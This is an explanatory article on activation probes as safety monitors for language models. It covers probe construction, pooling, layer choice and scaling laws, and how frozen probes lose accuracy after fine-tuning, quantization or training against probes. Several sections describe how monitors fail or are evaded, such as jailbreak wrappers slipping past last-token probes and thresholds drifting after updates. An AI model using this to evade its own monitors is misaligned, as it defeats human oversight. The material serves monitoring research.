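# Activation probes for predicting unsafe model behaviour, and their accuracy after safety interventions

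## What a probe reads, and what it means for a probe to be robust

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes numbers a language model computes while processing a conversation and turns them into a score for a safety-related property, such as whether the user's request is harmful, whether the model is about to refuse, or whether an answer is deceptive. Probes need little extra compute because the model computes these numbers anyway. A linear probe only adds a weighted sum, while using a second language model would require running it on the same conversation.

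Developers fit a probe to one version of a model and then change the model by training it to refuse more requests, adapting it for a customer or compressing it to save money. The probe still produces scores after each change, but a given score may no longer mean the same thing.

### From text to activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass the tokens through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that suits probes. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In each layer, an attention step copies information into the token's vector from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small neural network called an MLP processes each token's vector separately. Both steps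 add their results to the vector, so at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Here, an activation is the residual-stream vector of one token after one layer. Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. It matters which token a probe reads, because attention lets a token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The last token of a request is therefore the first whose activations can reflect the whole request. Chat software then adds a few fixed tokens to mark that the model's turn is next,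 and the model computes the first word of its answer at the last of these.

A linear probe scores one activation x with the formula

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

where d is the length of the vector. To fit the probe, a developer collects texts with known labels, runs them through the model, stores the activations and searches for the weights w and the constant b that give positive cases high scores and negative cases low ones. The model's own weights stay as they are. For Llama-2-7B the whole probe is 4,097 numbers.

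Probes began as a diagnostic tool for image recognition. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a linear classifier at successive depths of ResNet-50 and found that the error in naming the pictured object fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. They compared their probes to thermometers because both measure something without influencing it. They also noted that later layers cannot add information about the picture but can rearrange it so that a weighted sum picks it out, which still matters for interpreting a probe's result. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, applied the idea to truthfulness in language models. They trained small neural networks to classify activations from true and false statements on topics such as cities, animals and companies,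 always testing on a topic left out of training. At the best layer, accuracy averaged 71% for one model and 83% for another. They also proposed running the classifier alongside the model as a monitor, to mark or delete false statements as they appear. Later researchers fitted probes for deception and for high-stakes conversations, and Google now uses probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of its Gemini models.

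### Ten requests and a threshold

The table lists ten invented requests with invented scores from a probe for harmful requests. The threshold is 1.0, so any request that scores 1.0 or more raises an alarm. The last two columns show the same requests after a change to the model that adds 0.6 to every score.

| Request about | Label | Score | Alarm | Score after shift | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
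| Building a pipe bomb | harmful | 3.0 | yes | 3.6 | yes |
| Writing a phishing email | harmful | 2.4 | yes | 3.0 | yes |
| Stealing a neighbour's parcels | harmful | 1.5 | yes | 2.1 | yes |
| Killing a frozen Python process | harmless | 1.2 | yes | 1.8 | yes |
| Forging a doctor's note | harmful | 0.8 | no | 1.4 | yes |
| A poisoning in a detective story | harmless | 0.5 | no | 1.1 | yes |
| Secretly reading a partner's messages | harmful | 0.3 | no | 0.9 | no |
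| Removing a wine stain | harmless | −0.4 | no | 0.2 | no |
| Converting cups to grams | harmless | −1.1 | no | −0.5 | no |
| Naming a cat | harmless | −2.0 | no | −1.4 | no |

Before the shift, the probe flags three of the five harmful requests, a true-positive rate (also called recall) of 60%. It also flags one of the five harmless requests, a false-positive rate of 20%. Together, these two rates are its operating point. Its precision, the share of flagged requests that are harmful, is three out of four, or 75%.

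AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Five harmful and five harmless requests make 25 pairs, and the harmful request scores higher in 22 of them. In the other three, the Python request outscores the doctor's note and the partner's messages, and the detective story outscores the partner's messages. AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy requires a threshold.

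Adding 0.6 to every score leaves their order unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.88. But the doctor's note and the detective story now cross the threshold, which raises the true-positive rate to 80%, doubles the false-positive rate to 40% and lowers precision to 67%. If 0.6 were subtracted instead, the probe would flag two harmful requests and no harmless ones, and it would miss the parcels.

The same thing happens with real models. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold so that at most 1% of a stored set of harmless prompts would trigger it, then swapped the underlying model, Mistral-7B, for its instruction-trained release. On fresh harmless prompts, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. The update stretched the scores as well as shifting them, whereas the scores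 in the table only shifted.

An increase of that size matters more when harmful requests are rare, because precision depends on how common they are. Half of the requests in the table are harmful. Suppose that in real traffic one in a thousand is harmful, and that the probe catches 60% of those. Out of 10,000 requests, it would catch 6 of the 10 harmful ones. It would also raise about 100 false alarms at a false-positive rate of 1%, and about 1,500 at 15%.

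A badly placed threshold can also make a useful probe look poor. When Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on 245 statements written by a language model, the layer 28 version had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%, because the default threshold of 0.5 classified too many statements as true. They used 30% of the statements to choose a better threshold, which averaged about 0.88, and accuracy on the remaining statements rose to 71%.

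Moving the threshold does not always recover most of the lost accuracy. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, damaged artificial scores in two ways. A large uniform shift left AUROC unchanged but cut accuracy at the old threshold from 0.735 to 0.550, and a new threshold recovered 91% of the loss. Weakening the signal relative to the noise lowered AUROC by up to 0.13, and a new threshold recovered only 17 to 37% of the lost accuracy. Because these cases were constructed, they show what each measure can detect, but not how often real updates cause either kind of damage.

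### The changes a probe has to survive

Six kinds of change to models recur in the research. Some are safety interventions, and others are routine updates that developers make to reduce cost, improve skills or customize the model. Several of the techniques can be used for either, depending on the training data or the reward.

| Change | What it does | Safety or routine |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Trains the model to imitate example answers | Safety if the examples show refusals or safe answers, otherwise routine |
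| Preference training, such as direct preference optimization (DPO) | Trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other | Safety if the preferences favour safe answers, otherwise routine |
| Reinforcement learning | Lets the model write answers, grades them and makes highly graded answers more likely | Safety if the grade rewards safe behaviour, otherwise routine |
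| LoRA | Trains small added matrices in place of the full set of weights | Either, since it is a cheap way to carry out the training above |
| Quantization | Stores weights or activations at lower numerical precision | Routine |
| Probe penalty | Lowers the model's reward, or raises its training loss, when a probe's score is high | Safety |

A chat model often goes through several of these interventions in a row. For example, OLMo-2's developers released separate versions of the open model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final stage. Unlike the other interventions, the probe penalty trains the model on the same measurement that the monitor relies on.

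After such a change, researchers can apply the old probe to the new model without modifying it (a frozen probe) to test whether the existing monitor still works. Or they can fit a new probe to the new model's activations (a refitted probe) to test whether a linear classifier can still find the information there.

### Three senses of robustness

When someone reports that a probe is robust to a change, they may mean any of three things, none of which guarantees the others. The first is that its ranking held, so harmful cases still score above harmless ones. The second is that its operating point held, so the old threshold still gives about the same false-positive and true-positive rates. The third is that its score still predicts the model's behaviour as well as before.

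Ranking is the most commonly reported, and it does not always hold. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) retested frozen linear probes for four safety-related properties on two open models after twelve routine updates. Quantization alone lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning did so in 43%, a figure that combines adapters for general instructions, refusals and removing personal information. Refitting the probes to the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still present in a form the frozen probes could no longer detect.

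A toy case shows how that can happen. Each activation is two numbers, and the probe has w = (1, 0) and b = −1, so the activation (3, 1) scores 2. An update then swaps the two numbers everywhere, and the rest of the network adjusts so that every output stays the same. The activation becomes (1, 3), which the frozen probe scores 0. A refitted probe with w = (0, 1) and the same b scores it 2 again. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove a general version for the last layer before the output. Under mild conditions, two models with identical outputs have activations there that differ by an invertible linear map A and a constant shift c. If the new activation is Ax + c, the weights that reproduce the old score are (A⁻¹)ᵀw, with b adjusted to match, so there is no reason to expect the old w to still be right. Identical outputs are an idealization, and the theorem does not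 show how much a given update will change the activations.

One experiment separates all three senses. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained 138 versions of eight chat models on ordinary data such as general instructions, code and maths problems. As a side effect, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. The team had fitted probes for harmful requests on the original models, and applied them to the new versions without retraining them.

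At the last token of the request, AUROC was still at least 0.9987 in every version, and accuracy at the old threshold was still at least 97.7%. But one version of Ministral-8B complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests, up from 24.3% before the training. A high score had therefore gone from indicating a request that the model would probably not fulfil to indicating one that it almost certainly would.

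At the last marker token, just before the answer begins, AUROC stayed at 0.981 or above, but the old threshold missed a median 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. Scores at this token partly followed behaviour, since the requests that a model went on to fulfil had moved furthest towards the harmless side. The near-perfect AUROC figures somewhat overstate the probes' accuracy, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. Even on the original models, the same probes had an AUROC of only 0.83 to 0.96 when tested on requests from unfamiliar collections against ordinary requests.

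The probe in that experiment was meant to recognize harmful requests, and at the request token it continued to do so. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a user asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a graphic depiction of domestic violence and the model declined. Two probes read the same layer, one fitted to recognize harmful requests and the other to predict unsafe answers. The harmful-request probe gave 0.998 and the unsafe-answer probe gave 0.069, and both were right. The 0.998 score would be correct for filtering incoming requests, but using it to predict the model's answer would have misclassified a safe refusal as unsafe.

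## How a probe is built: examples, layer, tokens and classifier

The two probes in the domestic-violence example disagreed because they were trained on different labels. A developer also chooses which tokens and layer to read, how to compute the weights, and how to turn many tokens into one score. Bajwa and Poesio compared several methods for the last two choices, for three behaviours, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with 32 layers.

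### Examples and tokens

Developers usually train a probe on contrasting examples. Half of them show the behaviour and half do not, and everything else stays as similar as possible. Bajwa and Poesio used these contrasts:

| Behaviour | What differs between the examples | Tokens the probe reads |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The system prompt (the instructions that open a chat) calls the assistant honest or deceptive; the assistant then begins the same true fact | The unfinished fact |
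| High-stakes awareness | The user describes a situation in which little or much is at stake | The user's message |
| Sycophancy | A professor states a false belief, and the assistant corrects it or agrees | The assistant's reply |

The choice of tokens can make the task trivial. In the deception pairs, the system prompt contains the word "honest" or "deceptive", so a probe applied to the prompt's tokens could succeed by recognizing that word. The unfinished fact is identical in both versions, so any difference in its activations must come from the system prompt through attention. For high-stakes conversations, Bajwa and Poesio left out the chat template's fixed formatting tokens, which made up 53% of the training tokens and were the same in both classes. Among the non-sycophantic examples, 29% show the assistant agreeing with a professor who is right, so a probe that detects only agreement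 would misclassify those.

Public AI safety datasets often contain words that give away the label. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained a classifier that only counts words and word pairs, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on each of 14 public datasets. A probe can therefore score well on such data without using the model's internal representation of harm. Wu and Wei instead built six datasets of minimal pairs, in which two texts share every word except those that decide the label. For example, one request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound notes" at home, and its harmless counterpart asks about "stage money notes".

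### The layer

To choose a layer, Bajwa and Poesio fitted a simple probe at each of the 32 layers and took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out parts of the training data. That was layer 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes awareness. They suggest that more complex properties become readable at later layers, as with sycophancy, which depends on both the reply and whether the professor's claim is true. The exact choice made little difference for deception, where every layer from 11 to 20 had an AUROC of at least 0.996.

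Wu and Wei used true and false statements to run the same kind of search on seven sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The best layer was always 64 to 80% of the way through the model. Using the last layer instead raised the error (1 − AUROC) by 0.018 to 0.085. Probes on the first layer performed close to chance.

A developer who tries every layer on the test set and reports the best result will overstate the probe's accuracy. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which describes probes for harmful behaviour by AI agents, avoids this by choosing the layer on validation data. It then refits the probe on all the training data and tests it once on the test set.

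### The classifier

The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean activation of the examples with the behaviour and μ⁻ the mean of those without it. The score of an activation x is θ·x. Nothing has to be trained, but the direction ignores how widely the examples scatter around their means.

Logistic regression takes the scatter into account. It converts a linear score into a probability,

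p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

and searches for the w and b that minimize

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for examples with the behaviour and 0 for the others. The sum penalizes confident mistakes. The last term, called L2 regularization, penalizes large weights. With 4,096 weights and only a few hundred examples, many different directions separate the training data perfectly, and the penalty favours one that does so with small weights. Bajwa and Poesio set λ to 10, after rescaling each entry of the activations to mean 0 and variance 1.

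A two-dimensional example shows how the methods diverge. Suppose that harmless activations centre on (0, 0) and harmful ones on (2, 1). Both groups are bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 2 in the first number and 0.5 in the second, and the two numbers vary independently. The difference of means is (2, 1), which gives more weight to the first number, where the groups are further apart but overlap heavily. For groups like these, logistic regression with enough data and no penalty finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻), where Σ is the covariance matrix that describes the scatter within each group. Here that means dividing each difference by its variance:

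w = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)

The second number now has eight times the weight of the first. The group averages are 5 points apart along both directions, but the standard deviation of the scores within a group is 4.03 for difference of means and 2.24 for logistic regression, which gives AUROCs of about 0.81 and 0.94. Suppose the threshold is halfway between the groups, at a score of 2.5. A harmless activation at (3, 0) then raises a false alarm under difference of means, where it scores 6, but not under logistic regression, where it scores 1.5.

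A small neural network can also draw curved boundaries. With one hidden layer, its score is

s = v·ReLU(Wx + c) + b

where W is a matrix, c and v are vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For activations of 4,096 numbers and a hidden layer of 256 units, W alone has about a million weights, compared with 4,097 for a whole linear probe. Some networks are deeper, such as the one in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), which has hidden layers of 256, 64 and 32 units.

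### From many tokens to one score

These formulas score a single activation, but a text has an activation at every token. The table gives four common rules for pooling the scores of T tokens, where sₜ = w·xₜ + b is the score of token t. The last column shows the result of each rule for four tokens that score −1, 3, 0 and −2.

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s = s_T | −2 |
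| Mean | s = (s₁ + … + s_T) / T | 0 |
| Maximum | s = max(s₁, …, s_T) | 3 |
| Attention | s = α₁s₁ + … + α_T s_T, with αₜ = e^(q·xₜ) / Σᵤ e^(q·xᵤ) | 1.8 |

The attention rule is a weighted average whose weights come from a vector q, which the developer trains together with w and b. The example uses assumed weights of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. Averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation if the probe is linear, but the results can differ if it is a neural network.

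Maximum pooling works well for detecting short harmful passages in otherwise harmless text, but a single high-scoring token can trigger a false alarm, and this is more likely in longer texts. A common compromise, used in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), is to average the scores over each window of 16 tokens and take the highest average. Developers have designed other variants for monitoring very long inputs.

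Probes that score every token need a label for every token. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) gives each token the label of the whole answer, so even "the" is labelled harmful when it appears in a harmful answer.

### How the choices interact

Bajwa and Poesio combined the two estimators with last-token, mean and attention pooling. Attention pooling needs training, so they paired it only with logistic regression, giving five probes per behaviour. They tested each probe on held-out examples similar to its training data and on unfamiliar data. For deception, the unfamiliar sets were AI Liar, with 54 examples in which the same answer follows an honest or a deceptive set-up, and Roleplaying, with 742 examples in which the answers themselves differ. For high-stakes awareness they used 2,984 real conversations, and for sycophancy 1,000 examples about arithmetic.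 The table gives the AUROCs.

| Probe | Deception: held-out | AI Liar | Roleplaying | High stakes: held-out | Real conversations | Sycophancy: held-out | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.669 | 0.885 | 0.687 | 0.976 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 0.962 | 0.737 | 0.928 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.996 | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.968 | 0.686 | 0.975 | 0.847 |
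| Logistic regression, mean | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.993 | 0.774 | 0.970 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.996 | 0.755 | 0.974 | 0.861 |

No combination of these choices performs best on every task. Whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the whole situation, and the probes that used every token did best on the real conversations. The sycophancy replies share a template and differ mainly in their final words ("the city of Bishkek is in Germany" or "in Kyrgyzstan"). Last-token pooling uses an activation close to those words, while mean pooling dilutes the difference by averaging over the shared text.

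Changing the test data affected performance more than changing the probe. Three deception probes scored perfectly on held-out examples, but none exceeded 0.706 on Roleplaying. The drop was even larger at a strict threshold. With the false-positive rate set to 1%, logistic regression with mean pooling caught 86.2% of high-stakes cases in the held-out data but only 5.1% in the real conversations.

### The best detector is often a poor steering direction

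Researchers also use a probe's direction to steer a model, by adding it to the activations while the model runs. If the model's behaviour changes, that is evidence that the direction plays a causal role. Bajwa and Poesio gave the model a transcript without the behaviour, added a direction to its activations, and asked whether the behaviour was present. They scored the effect on a scale from 0, for no change in the model's answer, to 1, for as large a change as if the transcript had contained the behaviour.

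For deception and high-stakes awareness, logistic regression with mean pooling detected best on unfamiliar data, and difference of means steered best. At the highest steering strength on the real conversations, difference of means moved the answer by 1.34, compared with 0.68 for attention pooling and 0.32 for logistic regression with mean pooling. For sycophancy, by contrast, difference of means at the last token detected best, and the attention probe's direction steered best, with an effect of 0.77 on arithmetic.

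The reversal may come from the data as much as from the behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio steered only with directions from mean and attention pooling, so they never tried the best sycophancy detector. Mean pooling had also averaged the one part of the reply that mattered with the rest, which put the other two directions at a disadvantage. They also did not check how well the probes tell sycophantic agreement from honest agreement, so the AUROCs for sycophancy may partly measure agreement.

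Steering also changed the model's judgement of a transcript more reliably than it changed what the model wrote. Another model rated how high-stakes the replies sounded on the real conversations, and steering with the same difference-of-means direction raised that rating only from 1.67 to 2.38 out of 10.

The two-dimensional example suggests why the best direction for detection can differ from the best one for steering. Adding (2, 1) to the average harmless activation produces the average harmful one. The direction (0.5, 4) separates the groups well, but a step along it does not lead from one group to the other, because it changes the second number eight times as much as the first, and the groups differ mainly in the first.

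Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the difference of means and the logistic-regression direction on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. For both truthfulness and positive sentiment, the best detector was closer to the logistic-regression direction in all three models. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. The best steering direction was always closer to the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21 to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means, though for sentiment the two steered about equally well. A high AUROC is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on the direction the probe reads.

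### What the last token can miss

Many safety probes read only the last token of a prompt, because its activation can reflect everything before it, though it need not retain every detail. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested such probes on jailbreaks, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get around a model's safety training, such as a role-play. The probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda compared their detection rates on the same kind of harmful request with and without a wrapper, and measured false alarms on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

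| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Harmful requests, wrapped | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless prompts (XSTest) | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more wrapped requests but also add to the already frequent false alarms. A larger probe did not reliably help. These probes first compress the activation to 64 numbers. Raising that to 1,024 improved detection by about 6 points on Llama but worsened it by 8 points on OLMo3.

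Doda then applied the same probes to every token of the missed prompts. A search located the original request inside the wrapper for 35 to 55% of the misses, and in all of these at least one token of the request scored above the threshold. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.174.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because harmless prompts also have high-scoring tokens. When Doda took the maximum over all tokens, the probes flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt, and the average maximum for XSTest on Llama was also 0.998. The probes were trained only on last tokens, which may explain why their scores on other tokens are unreliable.

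A method that follows the whole sequence gives better evidence. Doda fitted two statistical models of how activations change from token to token, one on plain harmful prompts and one on harmless prompts, and scored each new prompt by which model fitted it better. This caught 97 to 98% of the wrapped requests and lowered the false alarm rate on XSTest to between 6 and 15%, even though Doda chose the threshold without using any jailbreaks. The activations therefore still contained the information, but the last-token probes could not recover it.

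### When a non-linear probe helps

For recognizing harmful requests, curved boundaries bring small gains. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, compared several classifiers on WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 87,000 training prompts, many of them written to evade detection. Their own design starts from a linear probe and adds terms for interactions between entries of the activation:

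s = w₀ + w·x + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·x)² + …

with powers up to the fifth. Each λᵣ is a trained number and each uᵣ a trained vector. The monitor can stop after the linear part when the answer is clear and compute the later terms only for doubtful prompts. The table gives test F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, in percent.

| Model | Linear | Neural network | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
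| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe gained at most 1.35 points over the linear probe overall, though its accuracy gains reached 10% for some categories of harm. The linear probes scored 10 to 12 points lower on the test set than on validation prompts drawn from the training data, so unfamiliar prompts reduced performance much more than the linear boundary did.

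Wu and Wei found that replacing a linear probe with a neural network of 256 hidden units did not help to separate true statements from false ones, even with a million labels. AUROC changed by an average of −0.001 across 13 models. With little data, the neural network's extra flexibility can make the probe worse. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), linear probes made 69 detections in 72 tests for bias in language-model activations, while small neural networks made 53.

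A linear score can pick out cases where two properties are both present, but not cases where exactly one is. Lee and Kondor studied a safety example, a mismatch between request and response, in which the model either fulfils a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Let r be 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one, and let f be 1 for a refusal and −1 for compliance. The mismatches are then (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the appropriate responses are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). For any linear score ar + cf + b, the scores of the two mismatches add up to 2b, and so do those of the two appropriate responses, so the mismatches cannot both score higher than both appropriate responses. The product −rf separates the two groups because it is 1 for every mismatch and −1 for every appropriate response.

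In an artificial dataset with this structure, Lee and Kondor's linear probe had an accuracy of 50%, which is chance, and a probe with squared terms and products reached 100%. On real safety data, they combined the scores of two probes, one for risk and one for refusal. A linear combination had an AUROC of 0.906, and adding a product term raised it to 0.976. The linear version probably did so well because the four pairings of risk and refusal were not equally common or equally clear. When a developer can name the two properties, fitting a linear probe to each and multiplying their scores is simpler than training a large network on the raw activations.

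### More labels and larger models

Wu and Wei measured how much data a probe needs by training on 32 to one million labels from 20 base models, which are models that have learned to predict text but have had no chat or safety training. Their main probe reads every layer at every token and takes the maximum of smoothed scores. With a million labels, its error on true and false statements fell from 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 on the largest, close to the power law

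E(N) = 0.15 × N^−0.22

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of model size lowers the error by about 14%. In other model families the reduction ranged from 7% to 24%.

With D labels, the error is approximately

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N)

An error of 0.5 is chance, and E(N) is the floor that the probe's error approaches as the number of labels grows. For the 7-billion-parameter model, whose floor is about 0.10, the formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels, 0.14 with 10,000 and 0.10 with 100,000. These values typically differ from the measured error by about 0.03. Larger models require fewer labels. Getting halfway from chance to the floor took about 8,200 labels for the smallest model and about 240 for the largest.

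The best probe also depends on the number of labels. On the 32-billion-parameter model, a linear probe on the last token was better below about 9,100 labels, and the probe that reads every layer was better above that. Similarly, using only the last token beat pooling the last 64 tokens with learned weights when there were 100 labels, but with 10,000 labels the learned weights had an error 0.025 to 0.046 lower.

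These laws can help a developer plan a probe for a model that is not yet available. When they were fitted on the smaller models of a family, they predicted the next larger model's error to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. They also hold for five other tasks, including jailbreaks and sycophancy, with different constants. But Wu and Wei drew their training and test examples from the same datasets, so the laws do not predict drops in performance on unfamiliar data like those that Bajwa and Poesio found.

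Deployed models have also gone through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Wu and Wei compared base and post-trained versions of OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, using last-token probes that classify statements as true or false. The post-trained columns cover the model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after the final stage.

| Model | Base, 1,000 labels | Post-trained, 1,000 labels | Base, 1 million labels | Post-trained, 1 million labels |
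|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 0.21 | 0.14–0.16 | 0.111 | about 0.096 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.15 | 0.10–0.11 | 0.072 | about 0.062 |

Post-training lowered the error at every number of labels. With a million labels, the errors of the three post-trained versions were within 0.002 of each other, so supervised fine-tuning had already produced the gain. Part of the gain may come from the chat format, because the probe reads a formatting token at the end of the prompt that the post-trained models have learned to use but that may have been rare in the base models' training data. The instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5 also had lower errors than their base models at all seven sizes. However, Wu and Wei fitted a new probe to every version, and a probe trained on the base model and reused without retraining could do much worse.

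## Predicting a refusal or a harmful answer before it is written

After a chat model has processed a request, but before it writes anything, its activations can indicate both whether the request is harmful and whether the model will refuse it. Harmfulness and refusal usually coincide because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests. A monitor could improve on the model's own behaviour when the model is about to fulfil a harmful request or refuse a harmless one.

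### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the chat template, which comes just before the model's answer. At each token, they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and another of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the requests the model had handled wrongly.

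| Request | Closer cluster at the last instruction token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Activations at the instruction token grouped by whether the request was harmful, and those at the template token grouped by whether the model refused. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at the template token. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

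The template-token result has another possible explanation, which the team acknowledged in a longer account of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. The model might answer a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless, in which case the activations at the template tokens would still be grouped by perceived harm. Steering can help to decide between the two explanations, but adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusals alone do not distinguish the directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For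 a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". A direction that represented harm should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly", so the refusal direction seems to promote the wording of a refusal.

A later study tested the distinction on 15 chat models. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, used the fact that models disagree about what to refuse. For two models A and B, they kept only the prompts that one refused and the other answered, and computed

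Π = π_A + π_B − 1,

where π_A is the AUROC with which A's probe score predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and π_B is the same for B. Suppose both scores reflect only how harmful a prompt looks, and rank the prompts identically. If the shared ranking gives π_A = 0.7, then π_B must be 0.3, because every prompt that A refused is one that B answered, and Π is 0. Π is positive only if each model's score follows that model's own decisions. The median was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the template token. For comparison, the probability that a model assigns to opening its answer with a refusal gave 0.45.

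One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it and Gemma-3-12B refused. At the template token, the monitor flagged the prompt only for Gemma, which matched what each model did. At the instruction token, it flagged the prompt only for Llama, a false alarm probably caused by the word "murder".

### Which of the two makes a better monitor

Zhao and colleagues built a monitor called Latent Guard that uses activations at the instruction token. At each layer, it compares the activation's similarity to the average for harmful requests with its similarity to the average for harmless ones. It flags the request if the first similarity minus the second, averaged across layers, is zero or more. On persuasion jailbreaks that had worked against Qwen2, Latent Guard was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. A harmfulness monitor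 needs varied training data because the harmfulness direction differs more between risk categories than the refusal direction does.

Mishra and colleagues tested the same monitor on 2,248 requests reworded to look more or less harmful than they were. The models refused a median of 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model itself refused.

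| Monitor | Harmful requests caught (median) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, instruction token | 23% |
| Linear probe, instruction token, 2,000 examples per class | 32% |
| Latent Guard, template token | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |

A monitor that read the instruction token made judgements largely independent of the model's decision, but it caught no more harmful requests than the model's own refusals did. A monitor that read the template token caught more, though much of that gain may come from how Mishra and colleagues labelled refusals, which was by searching replies for stock phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful requests that this method counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized, or refused in words the search did not cover. The template-token monitor was therefore partly detecting refusals that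 had been mislabelled as answers.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a similar overlap for guard models and internal monitors, and attributes much of it to wording, because explicit language triggers both the refusal and the alarm. A monitor's value therefore depends on how many requests it flags that the model would have answered, which an overall detection rate does not measure. Mishra and colleagues read one token at a time, so a probe that pools several tokens might still provide a more useful independent check.

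### HARC: training the two directions to move together

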